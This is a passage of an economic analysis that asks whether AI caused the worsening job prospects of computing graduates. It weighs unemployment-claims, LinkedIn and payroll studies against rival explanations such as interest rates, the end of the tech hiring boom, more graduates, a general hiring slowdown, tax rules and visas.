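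However, early 2022 was an unusually good time to have a computing job. The average risk for that year was more than a third below its 2015–19 level, so some of the rise was a return to normal. But in 2023–25, risk in computing was 19% higher than before the pandemic. The January version described risk after ChatGPT as comparable to pre-pandemic levels, but the October figures do not support that for computing.

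Only two of the other 21 groups, law and the arts, also ended above their 2015–19 level. Office and administrative support, the group second most exposed to AI, ended slightly below. The claims data therefore show that the decline in computing was more than a correction after a boom, but they do not show this for AI-exposed work in general.

A statistical search for sudden shifts in the claims data is weaker evidence on timing than it seems, because Frank and colleagues required at least 12 months between shifts. They found shifts in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 at every level of exposure, and another between April and June 2023 in the more exposed occupations, but none in November 2022. Once the search had placed a shift in April 2022, it could not place another until April 2023, which is when the next one appears in the two most exposed groups.

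The national averages may also miss what happened where most software companies are. They give every state equal weight, so California counts no more than Wyoming. California also reported no computing claimants in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020, probably because its occupation codes don't match the federal ones. The January version noted that computing claims rose after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California and Washington, and that timing alone could not rule out AI as a cause there.

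The main problem with using unemployment claims to study new graduates is that people who have never held a job generally can't claim. The claims data show when job losses among computing workers began to rise. In the payroll data, young workers' employment fell because companies hired fewer of them, and that drop in hiring could have begun at a different time.

### Interest rates as a rival explanation

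The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, at about the time when claims from exposed occupations turned upward. Frank and colleagues tested this explanation in the October version using the federal funds rate, which is the rate banks charge each other for overnight loans and the one the Federal Reserve steers. In simplified form, their regression is:

log(risk) = a × rate + b × (exposure × rate) + c × (exposure × after ChatGPT) + other terms

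The other terms account for differences between states, the time of year, exposure itself and anything that changed for all occupations after ChatGPT's release. The estimate b shows whether higher rates hurt exposed occupations more than others. The estimate c is the additional change in exposed occupations after the release, where an effect of AI should appear.

Without b in the model, c was large and highly significant, implying that risk in a fully exposed occupation rose by about 82% relative to an unexposed one after ChatGPT's release. With b included, c was slightly negative and no longer significant, and the AI-specific terms explained almost none of the remaining variation in risk.

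Interest rates alone could account for the shrinking advantage of exposed occupations. In a version of the model without ChatGPT terms, risk is 66% lower in a fully exposed occupation than in an unexposed one when the interest rate is zero, but only 19% lower when it is 5%.

This is strong evidence that a simple before-and-after comparison around November 2022 can mistake the effect of interest rates for the effect of AI. It is much weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. In the data, the federal funds rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so there are almost no examples of high rates without ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that rates caused the rise in unemployment. Because high rates and ChatGPT overlap so closely, a model that includes interest rates can also misattribute AI's effect to them.

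Interest rates were close to zero during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, when people in exposed occupations were also less likely to lose their jobs because they could work from home. Remote work may explain some of the apparent link between low rates and safe office jobs.

### First jobs on LinkedIn

Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to compare each graduating class's share of people starting exposed jobs with its share of people starting any job. The profiles came from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company that employs one of the study's authors. For example, if the class of 2021 makes up 10% of everyone starting a job in a given month, but 12% of those starting one in the most exposed tenth of occupations, its share of exposed jobs is 20% higher than its share of all jobs. If it makes up only 9% of those starting exposed jobs, its share is 10% lower.

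The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost the same pattern. They got more than their share of exposed jobs in the first four months after graduation, and this advantage faded after about six months. The classes of 2021, 2022 and 2023 did worse in their first few months and again about a year after graduating. For the classes of 2021 and 2022, the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. In the least exposed jobs, the classes did not differ significantly.

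These results suggest that something other than ChatGPT was already pushing new graduates out of exposed jobs. The October version adds a reason to doubt that exposure caused the decline. When Frank and colleagues sorted jobs by pay instead, the class of 2022 was between 9.5 and 16 percentage points short of its usual share in the top seven tenths of the pay scale after ChatGPT's release. This pattern was clearer than the one for exposure, so new graduates seem to have had less success getting better-paid jobs in general.

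A class's share of people starting exposed jobs can also fall without its members finding fewer jobs. If 1,000 new graduates and 9,000 other people start exposed jobs in a month, graduates make up 10% of the total. If a hiring boom then raises the number of other people to 11,500, the graduates' share falls to 8%, even though just as many of them found work. This may well have happened to the class of 2021, which looked for work when technology companies were hiring heavily. The early shortfall is therefore not clear proof that first jobs had become harder to get.

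### Job searches and the observation window

The January version also reported that, in the classes of 2017 to 2022, graduates whose first job was highly exposed started it between about half a month and a month sooner than classmates who went into unexposed work. In the classes of 2023 and 2024, they started it about half a month later.

Most of this reversal came from following recent classes for less time. The profile data end in December 2024, so they cover three full years for the class of 2017 but about 19 months for the class of 2023 and seven for the class of 2024. Graduates of 2023 who took two years to find a job are missing. If those slow searches more often led to unexposed jobs, leaving them out makes unexposed jobs look quicker to get than they were.

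In the October version, Frank and colleagues compared only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation. The class of 2023 still found exposed jobs about 0.11 months faster than unexposed ones. That gap is much smaller than the 0.59 months for the class of 2022, but it is within the range for the classes of 2017 to 2019. In a six-month comparison, the class of 2024 showed no clear difference. The October version therefore describes a narrowing of the gap instead of a reversal, although another part of its supplement still treats the reversal as central to the argument.

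The correction matters because a reversal right after ChatGPT's release would have supported an AI explanation. The corrected results look more like the end of an unusually good period for jobs exposed to AI.

### Graduates missing from the profiles

Almost 5.3 million of the profiles belong to people who finished their last degree between 2017 and 2024, but the analysis of job searches includes only the half who started a new job within three years of graduating. It therefore leaves out people who never found one, whose experience matters most if first jobs are disappearing, and people who stayed in a job they had started as students. If a computing graduate quickly settles for restaurant work, the analysis counts this as a short search ending in an unexposed job.

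People write their own career profiles, and graduates who are struggling may not keep theirs up to date. Frank and colleagues adjusted the mix of majors to match a federal survey of graduates and got similar results, but this adjustment can't correct for unemployed people missing from the profile data in every major.

The study has no separate results for computing graduates either. Computer and information sciences is not among the ten largest fields in the sample, even though 9.5% of first jobs were in computer and mathematical occupations. Many computing graduates may be listed under interdisciplinary studies, a field whose graduates went into jobs unusually exposed to AI.

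The pay data are also weak, because Revelio estimates pay from details such as job title, employer and location. The estimates rank occupations in much the same order as official wage data, but if a company cut its starting salary for junior developers without changing the job title, they might not show it. The results still suggest that the extra pay for exposed first jobs shrank. Estimated pay in jobs that were one standard deviation more exposed was 4.4% higher before ChatGPT's release and 1.3% higher afterwards.

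### Courses that teach exposed skills

Frank and colleagues found that graduates whose courses were more exposed to AI got their first jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, although they should have done worse if AI had made their skills less valuable. The study measured exposure by comparing the learning objectives in about three million university syllabi with lists of tasks that AI could speed up. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a job search about four and a half days shorter.

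That effect is small when the average search takes six months, and it is weak evidence about computing. By this measure, computing courses are only about as exposed as the average course, ranking 21st of 38 fields, below construction trades and cooking. New Mexico Junior College has the most exposed courses and Princeton University the least, because the measure gives higher scores to courses whose objectives read like a job description. It can't show whether learning to program is still worthwhile.

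The syllabi also end in 2017, so a 2023 graduate's score is based on courses taught before they started college. One in five of the programs has a score based on a single syllabus.

The January version claimed more broadly that exposed courses went with higher pay after ChatGPT and that they partly protected graduates who entered exposed jobs. The October version keeps the finding on shorter searches, but the general link with pay, at about 0.2%, was too small to detect reliably. The protective effect on search time disappeared when Frank and colleagues compared classes over the same 12 months, although a small effect on pay remained.

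### The reply from the payroll researchers

The Stanford payroll study has faced the same objection about timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet, the two Google economists who favor interest rates as the cause, called its AI explanation "flawed". Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that AI-exposed jobs were declining before ChatGPT, but argue that this decline was the end of a pandemic boom and that the later decline needs another explanation.

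Their argument compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, the most exposed fifth gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. By November 2022 it had returned to its pre-pandemic position, and by June 2026 it had lost about 17 more points. If the decline had only been the reversal of an earlier boom, it should have stopped near the end of 2022.

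The argument makes it hard to explain the whole decline as the end of the boom. It also fits the claims data for computing, where risk rose above its pre-pandemic level. But it does not show that AI caused the later part of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name remote work and disrupted education during the pandemic as other possible causes. The decline in the figures also did not accelerate after ChatGPT. The exposed group lost about five and a half points a year before November 2022 and slightly under five afterwards.

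Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap kept widening for years after interest rates peaked, even as they fell. This counts against rates as the only cause, but less than it might appear, because a lasting cut in hiring takes four years to work through the 22-to-25 age group. A cut made in late 2022 could still be widening the gap in mid-2026. An explanation based on interest rates would still have to account for why companies didn't start hiring again when borrowing became cheaper.

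Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) address interest rates more directly in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They found that occupations more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity hardly changed the payroll result.

That test measures sensitivity using interest-rate changes before 2020, so it mainly reflects how they affected industries that make goods. It may therefore miss what happened in 2022 to software companies that depended on cheap money from investors. It also doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones. The test makes interest rates a less likely explanation for exposed jobs as a whole, but they could still explain the decline in software.

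In the same February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that, when they compared jobs within the same company, the relative decline for exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. They concluded that earlier declines, and the steep fall in employment among young software developers, were at least partly due to other causes. In a later revision, they found the within-company results less stable, so the 2024 starting date is also uncertain.

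For the class of 2023, even the researchers best known for warning about AI give reasons to look for other causes. The timing makes an effect of AI more plausible for later classes. Frank and colleagues can say little about those classes because the career profiles they studied end in December 2024, before the class of 2025 graduated. In the October version, they describe their finding as a statement about the past, "not a forecast".

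## What else changed for computing graduates, and how to separate it from AI

When the class of 2023 entered the job market, technology companies had stopped expanding, employers in general were hiring less, more people were finishing computing degrees, and a new tax rule had made American programmers more expensive. Even without AI, any of these changes could lower the share of computing graduates in work, but they should leave different patterns in the data.

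### The technology hiring boom and its correction

Employment in the American information sector, which includes software publishers, fell by 8.5% between 2023 and 2026, according to *Class of 2026* from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies workers' pay and conditions. But the sector had only 2.0% fewer jobs in 2026 than in 2019, so it must have grown by about 7% between 2019 and 2023. Roughly three-quarters of the later loss reversed that growth. In a wider group of high-tech industries, which employ about one in ten young graduates, employment fell by only 0.7% after 2023.

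A small change in headcount can hide a large change in hiring. If a software company with 1,000 programmers wants to add 100 in a year when 150 leave, it has to hire 250. If it stops growing the next year, and only 100 leave because staff are nervous about moving, it hires 100. Hiring has fallen by 60% without any layoffs.

Funding for new companies also fell sharply. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) puts worldwide venture capital investment at $694 billion in 2021, $327 billion in 2023 and $354 billion in 2024. Software companies received between 44% and 59% of American venture funding every year from 2013 to 2024, so the fall affected them directly.

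If the correction alone explained the decline, outcomes would have dropped once, soon after 2022, and then leveled off. Graduates who rely on technology companies would have lost the most, and accountants would have lost little. Some of the evidence fits. In the American Community Survey, the clearest rise in computing unemployment came between 2022 and 2023, and in Singapore computing's lead over other subjects stopped shrinking after 2023. But the University of Georgia's full-time employment rate was still falling for the class of 2025, and outcomes also worsened for young people in AI-exposed occupations outside computing.

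### More graduates for the same jobs

NCES (2023), the federal agency for education statistics, counts every bachelor's degree by field.

| Academic year | Computing degrees | Change on the year before | All bachelor's degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 71,416 | – | 1,956,114 |
| 2017–18 | 79,597 | 11.5% | 1,980,665 |
| 2018–19 | 88,638 | 11.4% | 2,013,086 |
| 2019–20 | 97,054 | 9.5% | 2,038,682 |
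| 2020–21 | 104,883 | 8.1% | 2,066,463 |
| 2021–22 | 108,503 | 3.5% | 2,015,035 |

Computing degrees rose by 52% in five years, while all bachelor's degrees rose by 3%. Counts for later years come from other sources and don't quite match the federal one. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science has highest increase in bachelors earners* counts 112,720 people who earned computer science bachelor's degrees in 2022–23. *Bachelor's Programs*, from the Computing Research Association's survey of university departments, shows that a fixed group of 83 departments awarded a record 32,266 computer science degrees in 2025, up 12.8% in a year and 48.5% since 2020.

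A placement rate can fall because there are more graduates, even if employers want as many beginners as before. In an invented example, 1,000 people finish computing degrees in the first year and employers have 800 entry-level jobs for them, so the rate is 80%. Some years later, the number of graduates has risen by 40% to 1,400, but there are still 800 jobs. The rate is now 57%, and the number of graduates without a job has tripled from 200 to 600. Employers would have needed to offer 1,120 jobs to keep the rate at 80%.

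Extra supply and weaker demand both push pay down, but extra supply raises the number of graduates hired while weaker demand lowers it. Multiplying the share in work by the number of known outcomes in each college survey gives a rough count of graduates with jobs. By this count, about 78 computer science graduates from James Madison University's class of 2021 were working, and 98 from its class of 2025. At Michigan State the number barely changed, from 208 for the class of 2023 to 211 for the class of 2025. Bigger classes could explain much of the fall in the share in work at both universities, as at Maryland. At Georgia the number fell from 184 to 170 between the classes of 2022 and 2025, while the class grew by a third. Weaker demand seems likely there, although Georgia also lost track of more graduates, some of whom will have had jobs.

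Growth in the number of graduates doesn't explain the timing of the first drop well. Computing degrees had been growing by around 10% a year while the job market was good, and that growth had slowed by the time unemployment jumped in 2023. Employers had more probably stopped expanding and could no longer absorb the growing classes. The number of graduates is a better explanation for the class of 2025, because degrees jumped that year.

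Master's graduates add to the competition because many of them apply for the same junior jobs. According to the National Science Board, the number of computing master's degrees more than tripled between 2014 and 2024. NCES (2022) counted 24,514 in 2013–14, which implies at least 73,500 in 2024. The figure for 2021–22 was 51,338, so this would mean growth of over 40% in two years.

Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues (2025), in *No Country for Young Grads*, a Burning Glass Institute report, list a growing graduate glut among four interlocking causes of young graduates' difficulties. The others are AI taking over junior tasks, a post-pandemic shift to lean staffing and cautious hiring, and AI speeding up these changes. The federal counts support the idea of a glut much better for computing than for graduates in general, since the total number of bachelor's degrees was almost the same in 2021–22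 as three years earlier. (The number of graduates in the workforce can still grow while each year's class stays the same size.)

### Slower hiring across the economy

American employers in every industry now hire fewer people. The hires rate is the number of people hired in a month as a percentage of everyone employed. Its 12-month average fell from 4.43% in April 2022 to 3.42% by the end of 2024 and 3.32% in March 2026, according to the Economic Policy Institute. An employer of 100 people would make 53 hires a year at the April 2022 rate and 40 at the latest rate. Fewer people are leaving their jobs as well. New graduates can't wait out the slowdown in an existing job, as experienced programmers can.

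The Economic Policy Institute thinks this slowdown, rather than AI, is the main problem for young graduates. Hiring fell most in leisure and hospitality, where AI does little of the work, and fell less than average in the industries where young graduates are more likely to work. Another post in the institute's *Class of 2026* series compares young graduates with young people without degrees. On a scale of AI exposure where the average occupation scores zero, the graduates' jobs score 1.00 and the non-graduates' jobs score −0.61. Unemployment nevertheless rose by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years.

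Levanon and colleagues disagree, calling the causes structural and writing that young degree holders are "uniquely" seeing their prospects get worse. Minding the Campus' *Job Market for Recent College Grads 'Deteriorating Rapidly,' New Report Finds* quotes the report's findings that the unemployment gap between graduates and less educated people is the narrowest in 30 years and that layoff rates for young graduates have nearly doubled since before the pandemic. The narrow gap could result from a long-term trend that began well before ChatGPT. The rise in layoffs is hard to reconcile with the payroll records, in which young workers have become less likely to leave their employers.

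The Economic Policy Institute has the stronger argument about graduates as a whole, because a cause that mainly hurts workers exposed to AI should have hurt graduates more. Its evidence is much less informative about computing, because only 2.3% of young graduates work in the information sector, and programmers could have a terrible year without changing the average much. A general slowdown explains the part of computing's decline that other subjects shared, which in Singapore was about 13 of 14 points.

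### Taxes, offshoring and visas

Until 2022, American companies could deduct research costs, including programmers' salaries, from their taxable income in the year they paid them. From then on, a 2017 tax law required them to spread the deduction over five years, or 15 for work done abroad. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on American developers' salaries would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year (half of one-fifth, because the law treated the spending as starting mid-year). It would therefore owe 21% tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000, despite breaking even.

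The cost shrinks with time, because a company with steady spending is deducting the full amount again by its sixth year under the rule. The rule should therefore have hurt young, growing companies with little cash, and affected junior and senior hiring alike. A law passed in July 2025 restored the immediate deduction for domestic research. Software vacancies grew over the following year, which fits that timing, but a recovery from any other slump would look the same. The tax rule can't explain falling demand for customer service staff or what happened in Singapore.

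Offshoring became easier after companies learned to manage staff remotely during the pandemic. If offshoring caused the decline, a company's junior jobs in Ohio should disappear while similar ones open in India or Poland, whereas AI should reduce junior jobs in all three places. Graduate surveys don't record where an employer's other programmers work, so testing this requires the staffing records of international companies. The tax rule discouraged offshoring, since companies could deduct only about 3% of foreign salaries in the first year, and the 2025 law still spreads the deduction for work abroad over 15 years.

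Visa policy can raise or lower the share of graduates who find work. In September 2025 the American government imposed a $100,000 charge on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign programmers. The charge could help American graduates by reducing competition, but make it harder for some international graduates to find a sponsor. At the departments that answered the CRA survey, students who were not American residents earned 14% of computer science degrees in 2025. If the share of these graduates who found work fell by 20 percentage points and nothing changed for anyone else, the overall rate would drop by 2.8 points. But the charge came too late to affect the classes of 2023 and 2024, and overlapped with only the last few months of data collection for the class of 2025.

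### Changes in who takes the degree

A degree that grows by half in five years probably attracts different people. Some newcomers may have chosen computing for the salary and like programming less than earlier students. Many also took part of their schooling online during the pandemic. Average outcomes would then fall even if employers treated each kind of graduate as before.

The changes that show up in official data are too small to matter much. Women's share of computing bachelor's degrees rose from 17.6% in 2010–11 to 21.9% in 2020–21, according to NCES. Even if men's and women's employment rates differed by ten points, that shift would move the average by less than half a point. Differences in preparation or enthusiasm could have a bigger effect, but degree counts don't measure them. To account for them, researchers would need to compare graduates with the same grades and school test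 scores before and after 2022.

### What a 2019 baseline does to the decline

The change in the hires rate depends heavily on the starting date. All three rows use the same series and end in March 2026, when the 12-month average was 3.32%.

| Starting month | Hires rate | Fall by March 2026, in points | Fall as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 3.87% | 0.55 | 14% |
| April 2022 | 4.43% | 1.11 | 25% |
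| December 2022 | 4.20% | 0.88 | 21% |

Hiring fell by 21% measured from December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, and by 14% measured from 2019. More than a third of the fall since December 2022 only brought hiring back to its level before the pandemic. The starting date matters even more for the information sector, where the loss is 8.5% from 2023 and 2.0% from 2019.

A 2019 baseline predates the boom, but the comparison then includes the move to remote work and three more years of growth in the supply of graduates. Computing degrees rose by 22% between 2018–19 and 2021–22. A researcher could choose 2022 to strengthen the case against AI or 2019 to weaken it, so the best studies publish results for both starting years and the years in between.

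### Four ways AI could reduce first jobs

Most of the argument about AI depends on the claim that it does work juniors used to do. If so, junior hiring should fall at companies after they adopt the tools, fall most for tasks the tools do well, and keep falling as the tools improve. Testing this requires data from inside companies on who uses the tools, for which tasks, and how many beginners each team hires afterwards.

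Companies may also hold back because they expect AI to do that work soon. Hiring would then fall before the tools worked well, even at companies that had barely tried them. This would explain why exposed graduates did badly in early 2023. Wonkhe suggests that something similar is happening in Britain. It blames weak graduate hiring on economic uncertainty, and includes in that uncertainty "the idea that AI may one day start being useful". The best evidence would be hiring plans and board papers written at the time. This explanation should be kept separate from the first because hiring would recover if the expectations turned out to be wrong.

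Heavy spending on chips and data centers may also leave a company less money for salaries. If so, cuts should be larger at companies that spend more on computing hardware, and they should affect employees whatever their jobs, including marketing staff as well as programmers. Some graduates would gain from this spending. Rumage (2026), in *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*, describes the demand that data centers create for electrical and mechanical engineers.

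Finally, automated applications can slow recruitment in every subject without removing any jobs. If so, employers' recruitment systems would show more applications per vacancy and a longer wait to fill each one. Graduate survey results would look worse at six months but might barely change at 15 months.

### What difference-in-differences has to assume

For computing graduates and a comparison group, such as nursing graduates, the estimate from a difference-in-differences study is the sum of two parts:

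estimate = (AI's effect on computing − AI's effect on nursing) + (other effects on computing − other effects on nursing)

The estimate measures AI's effect only if computing and nursing graduates would have followed parallel trends without AI. Even then, it captures the full effect on computing only if AI did not affect nursing and employers did not react before the chosen starting date. The mix of people in each group must also stay the same throughout.

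The technology correction breaks the parallel-trends assumption because it hit the fields most exposed to AI. If full-time work falls by ten points in computing and four in nursing, the estimated loss is six points. The data would be the same whether the correction caused five of those points and AI caused one, or the reverse.

Checking for a pre-trend doesn't solve this, since only one of the two groups depends on software companies. A regression can't easily adjust for the correction either, because it needs plenty of fields with high AI exposure and few technology jobs, or the reverse. Comparing majors at the extremes helps little. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs ranking that puts computer science among the majors most at risk and nursing among the safest, but these two differ in both AI exposure and dependence on technology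 companies.

### Comparisons that could help

One way to separate AI's effect from the technology correction is to look at exposed fields outside technology. Management and quantitative methods is also among the riskiest majors in the Goldman Sachs ranking, and a fall in employment among its graduates would be harder to blame on software companies. The closest result so far is for occupations rather than majors. The gap in the Stanford payroll study barely changed when computer occupations were excluded, but that result can't show how much of programmers' job losses came from AI and how much from the correction.

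Comparing junior and senior programmers should cancel out anything that affects the whole profession. The economics blog Conversable Economist discusses a chart from a July 2026 Stanford policy brief. It shows the number of software developer jobs rising at almost the same pace in every age group for years, until late 2022. Afterwards jobs for developers under 30 fell, while those for older developers leveled off or kept growing. The split suggests something beyond a profession-wide slowdown, but a hiring freeze affects beginners most whatever causes it, so the comparison doesn't completely cancel out the hiring correction. The blog adds that remote work may have made companies doubt that they can supervise beginners.

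Studies in the United States and Denmark that compare companies with and without AI have reached conflicting results, and they are hard to interpret because companies choose when to adopt AI. A large company could run a much better test of how AI affects its own hiring by giving AI coding tools to some randomly chosen teams six months before the others.

Comparing countries with different interest rates would help separate the effects of AI from those of borrowing costs, because the same AI tools reached them at about the same time. Britain, Australia and Canada are poor choices because their central banks all raised rates sharply in 2022, and so is Singapore, where market rates rose with American ones. Japan kept its policy rate at or below zero until March 2024, so if job prospects for junior programmers there had worsened in 2023, expensive borrowing at home could not be the reason. Even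 this test is imperfect, because Japan's young population is shrinking and employers have fewer graduates to choose from. The international results so far mainly show that computing graduates in different countries started from very different positions.

### Falling enrollment and the classes still to come

Fewer students are choosing computing. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that undergraduate computing enrollment at four-year colleges fell by 8.4% in spring 2026, while total undergraduate enrollment grew by 1.3%. At the departments the CRA follows, the number of new computer science majors fell by 12.9% in 2025, from 23,712 to 20,664. MarketWatch (2026) found that Carleton College in Minnesota had 73 computer science majors in its senior class and 34 in its junior class.

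Fear of AI is probably part of the reason. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs found that students were moving away from majors exposed to AI in 2025–26 but saw no such pattern before 2024–25. But computing has lost students before without AI. After the dot-com crash, annual bachelor's degrees in computing kept rising for about three years, because those students had already started, and then fell 36%, from 59,488 in 2003–04 to 37,992 five years later.

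The same delay means that the recent fall will mostly affect classes from about 2028 onward, when it will start to make the job market look better than it is. In the invented example, there were 1,400 graduates for 800 jobs. If the class shrinks by 12.9% to about 1,220 and the number of jobs stays the same, the placement rate rises from 57% to 66%.

Comparisons with other subjects could mislead even more, because many students who avoid computing choose a subject that researchers might use for comparison. Engineering enrollment rose by 7.3% in 2025–26, according to Rumage. If 1,000 engineers had 800 jobs, and the number of engineers grew by 7.3% while the number of jobs stayed at 800, their placement rate would fall from 80% to just under 75%. A difference-in-differences study of the two invented groups would then find that computing had gained about 14 percentage points on engineering, even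 though demand for both was unchanged.

The number of people finishing graduate computing degrees will fall sooner because the courses are shorter. The National Student Clearinghouse found that graduate computing enrollment fell by 14.0% in fall 2025. Much of this decline is due to visas. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that the number of international graduate students in all subjects fell by about 10,000 that year after federal policies disrupted the visa process. From 2027, new bachelor's graduates should therefore face less competition from new master's graduates.

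The students who remain will also differ from those who leave. Of the bachelor's students who started computer science in fall 2024, 85.0% returned to college for a second fall, the lowest share among the ten largest fields, compared with 93.1% in engineering. Later classes will look more employable if the least committed students are dropping out or choosing other subjects, and less employable if the strongest are leaving because they have the most options. Some students have only switched to a degree with a different name. In a CRA survey that Rumage cites, 62% of 130 universities reported falling computer science enrollment, but AI programs grew at 56% of institutions and cybersecurity programs at 58%. If a college lists these programs separately, its computer science placement rate will cover a different group of students than it did in 2022.
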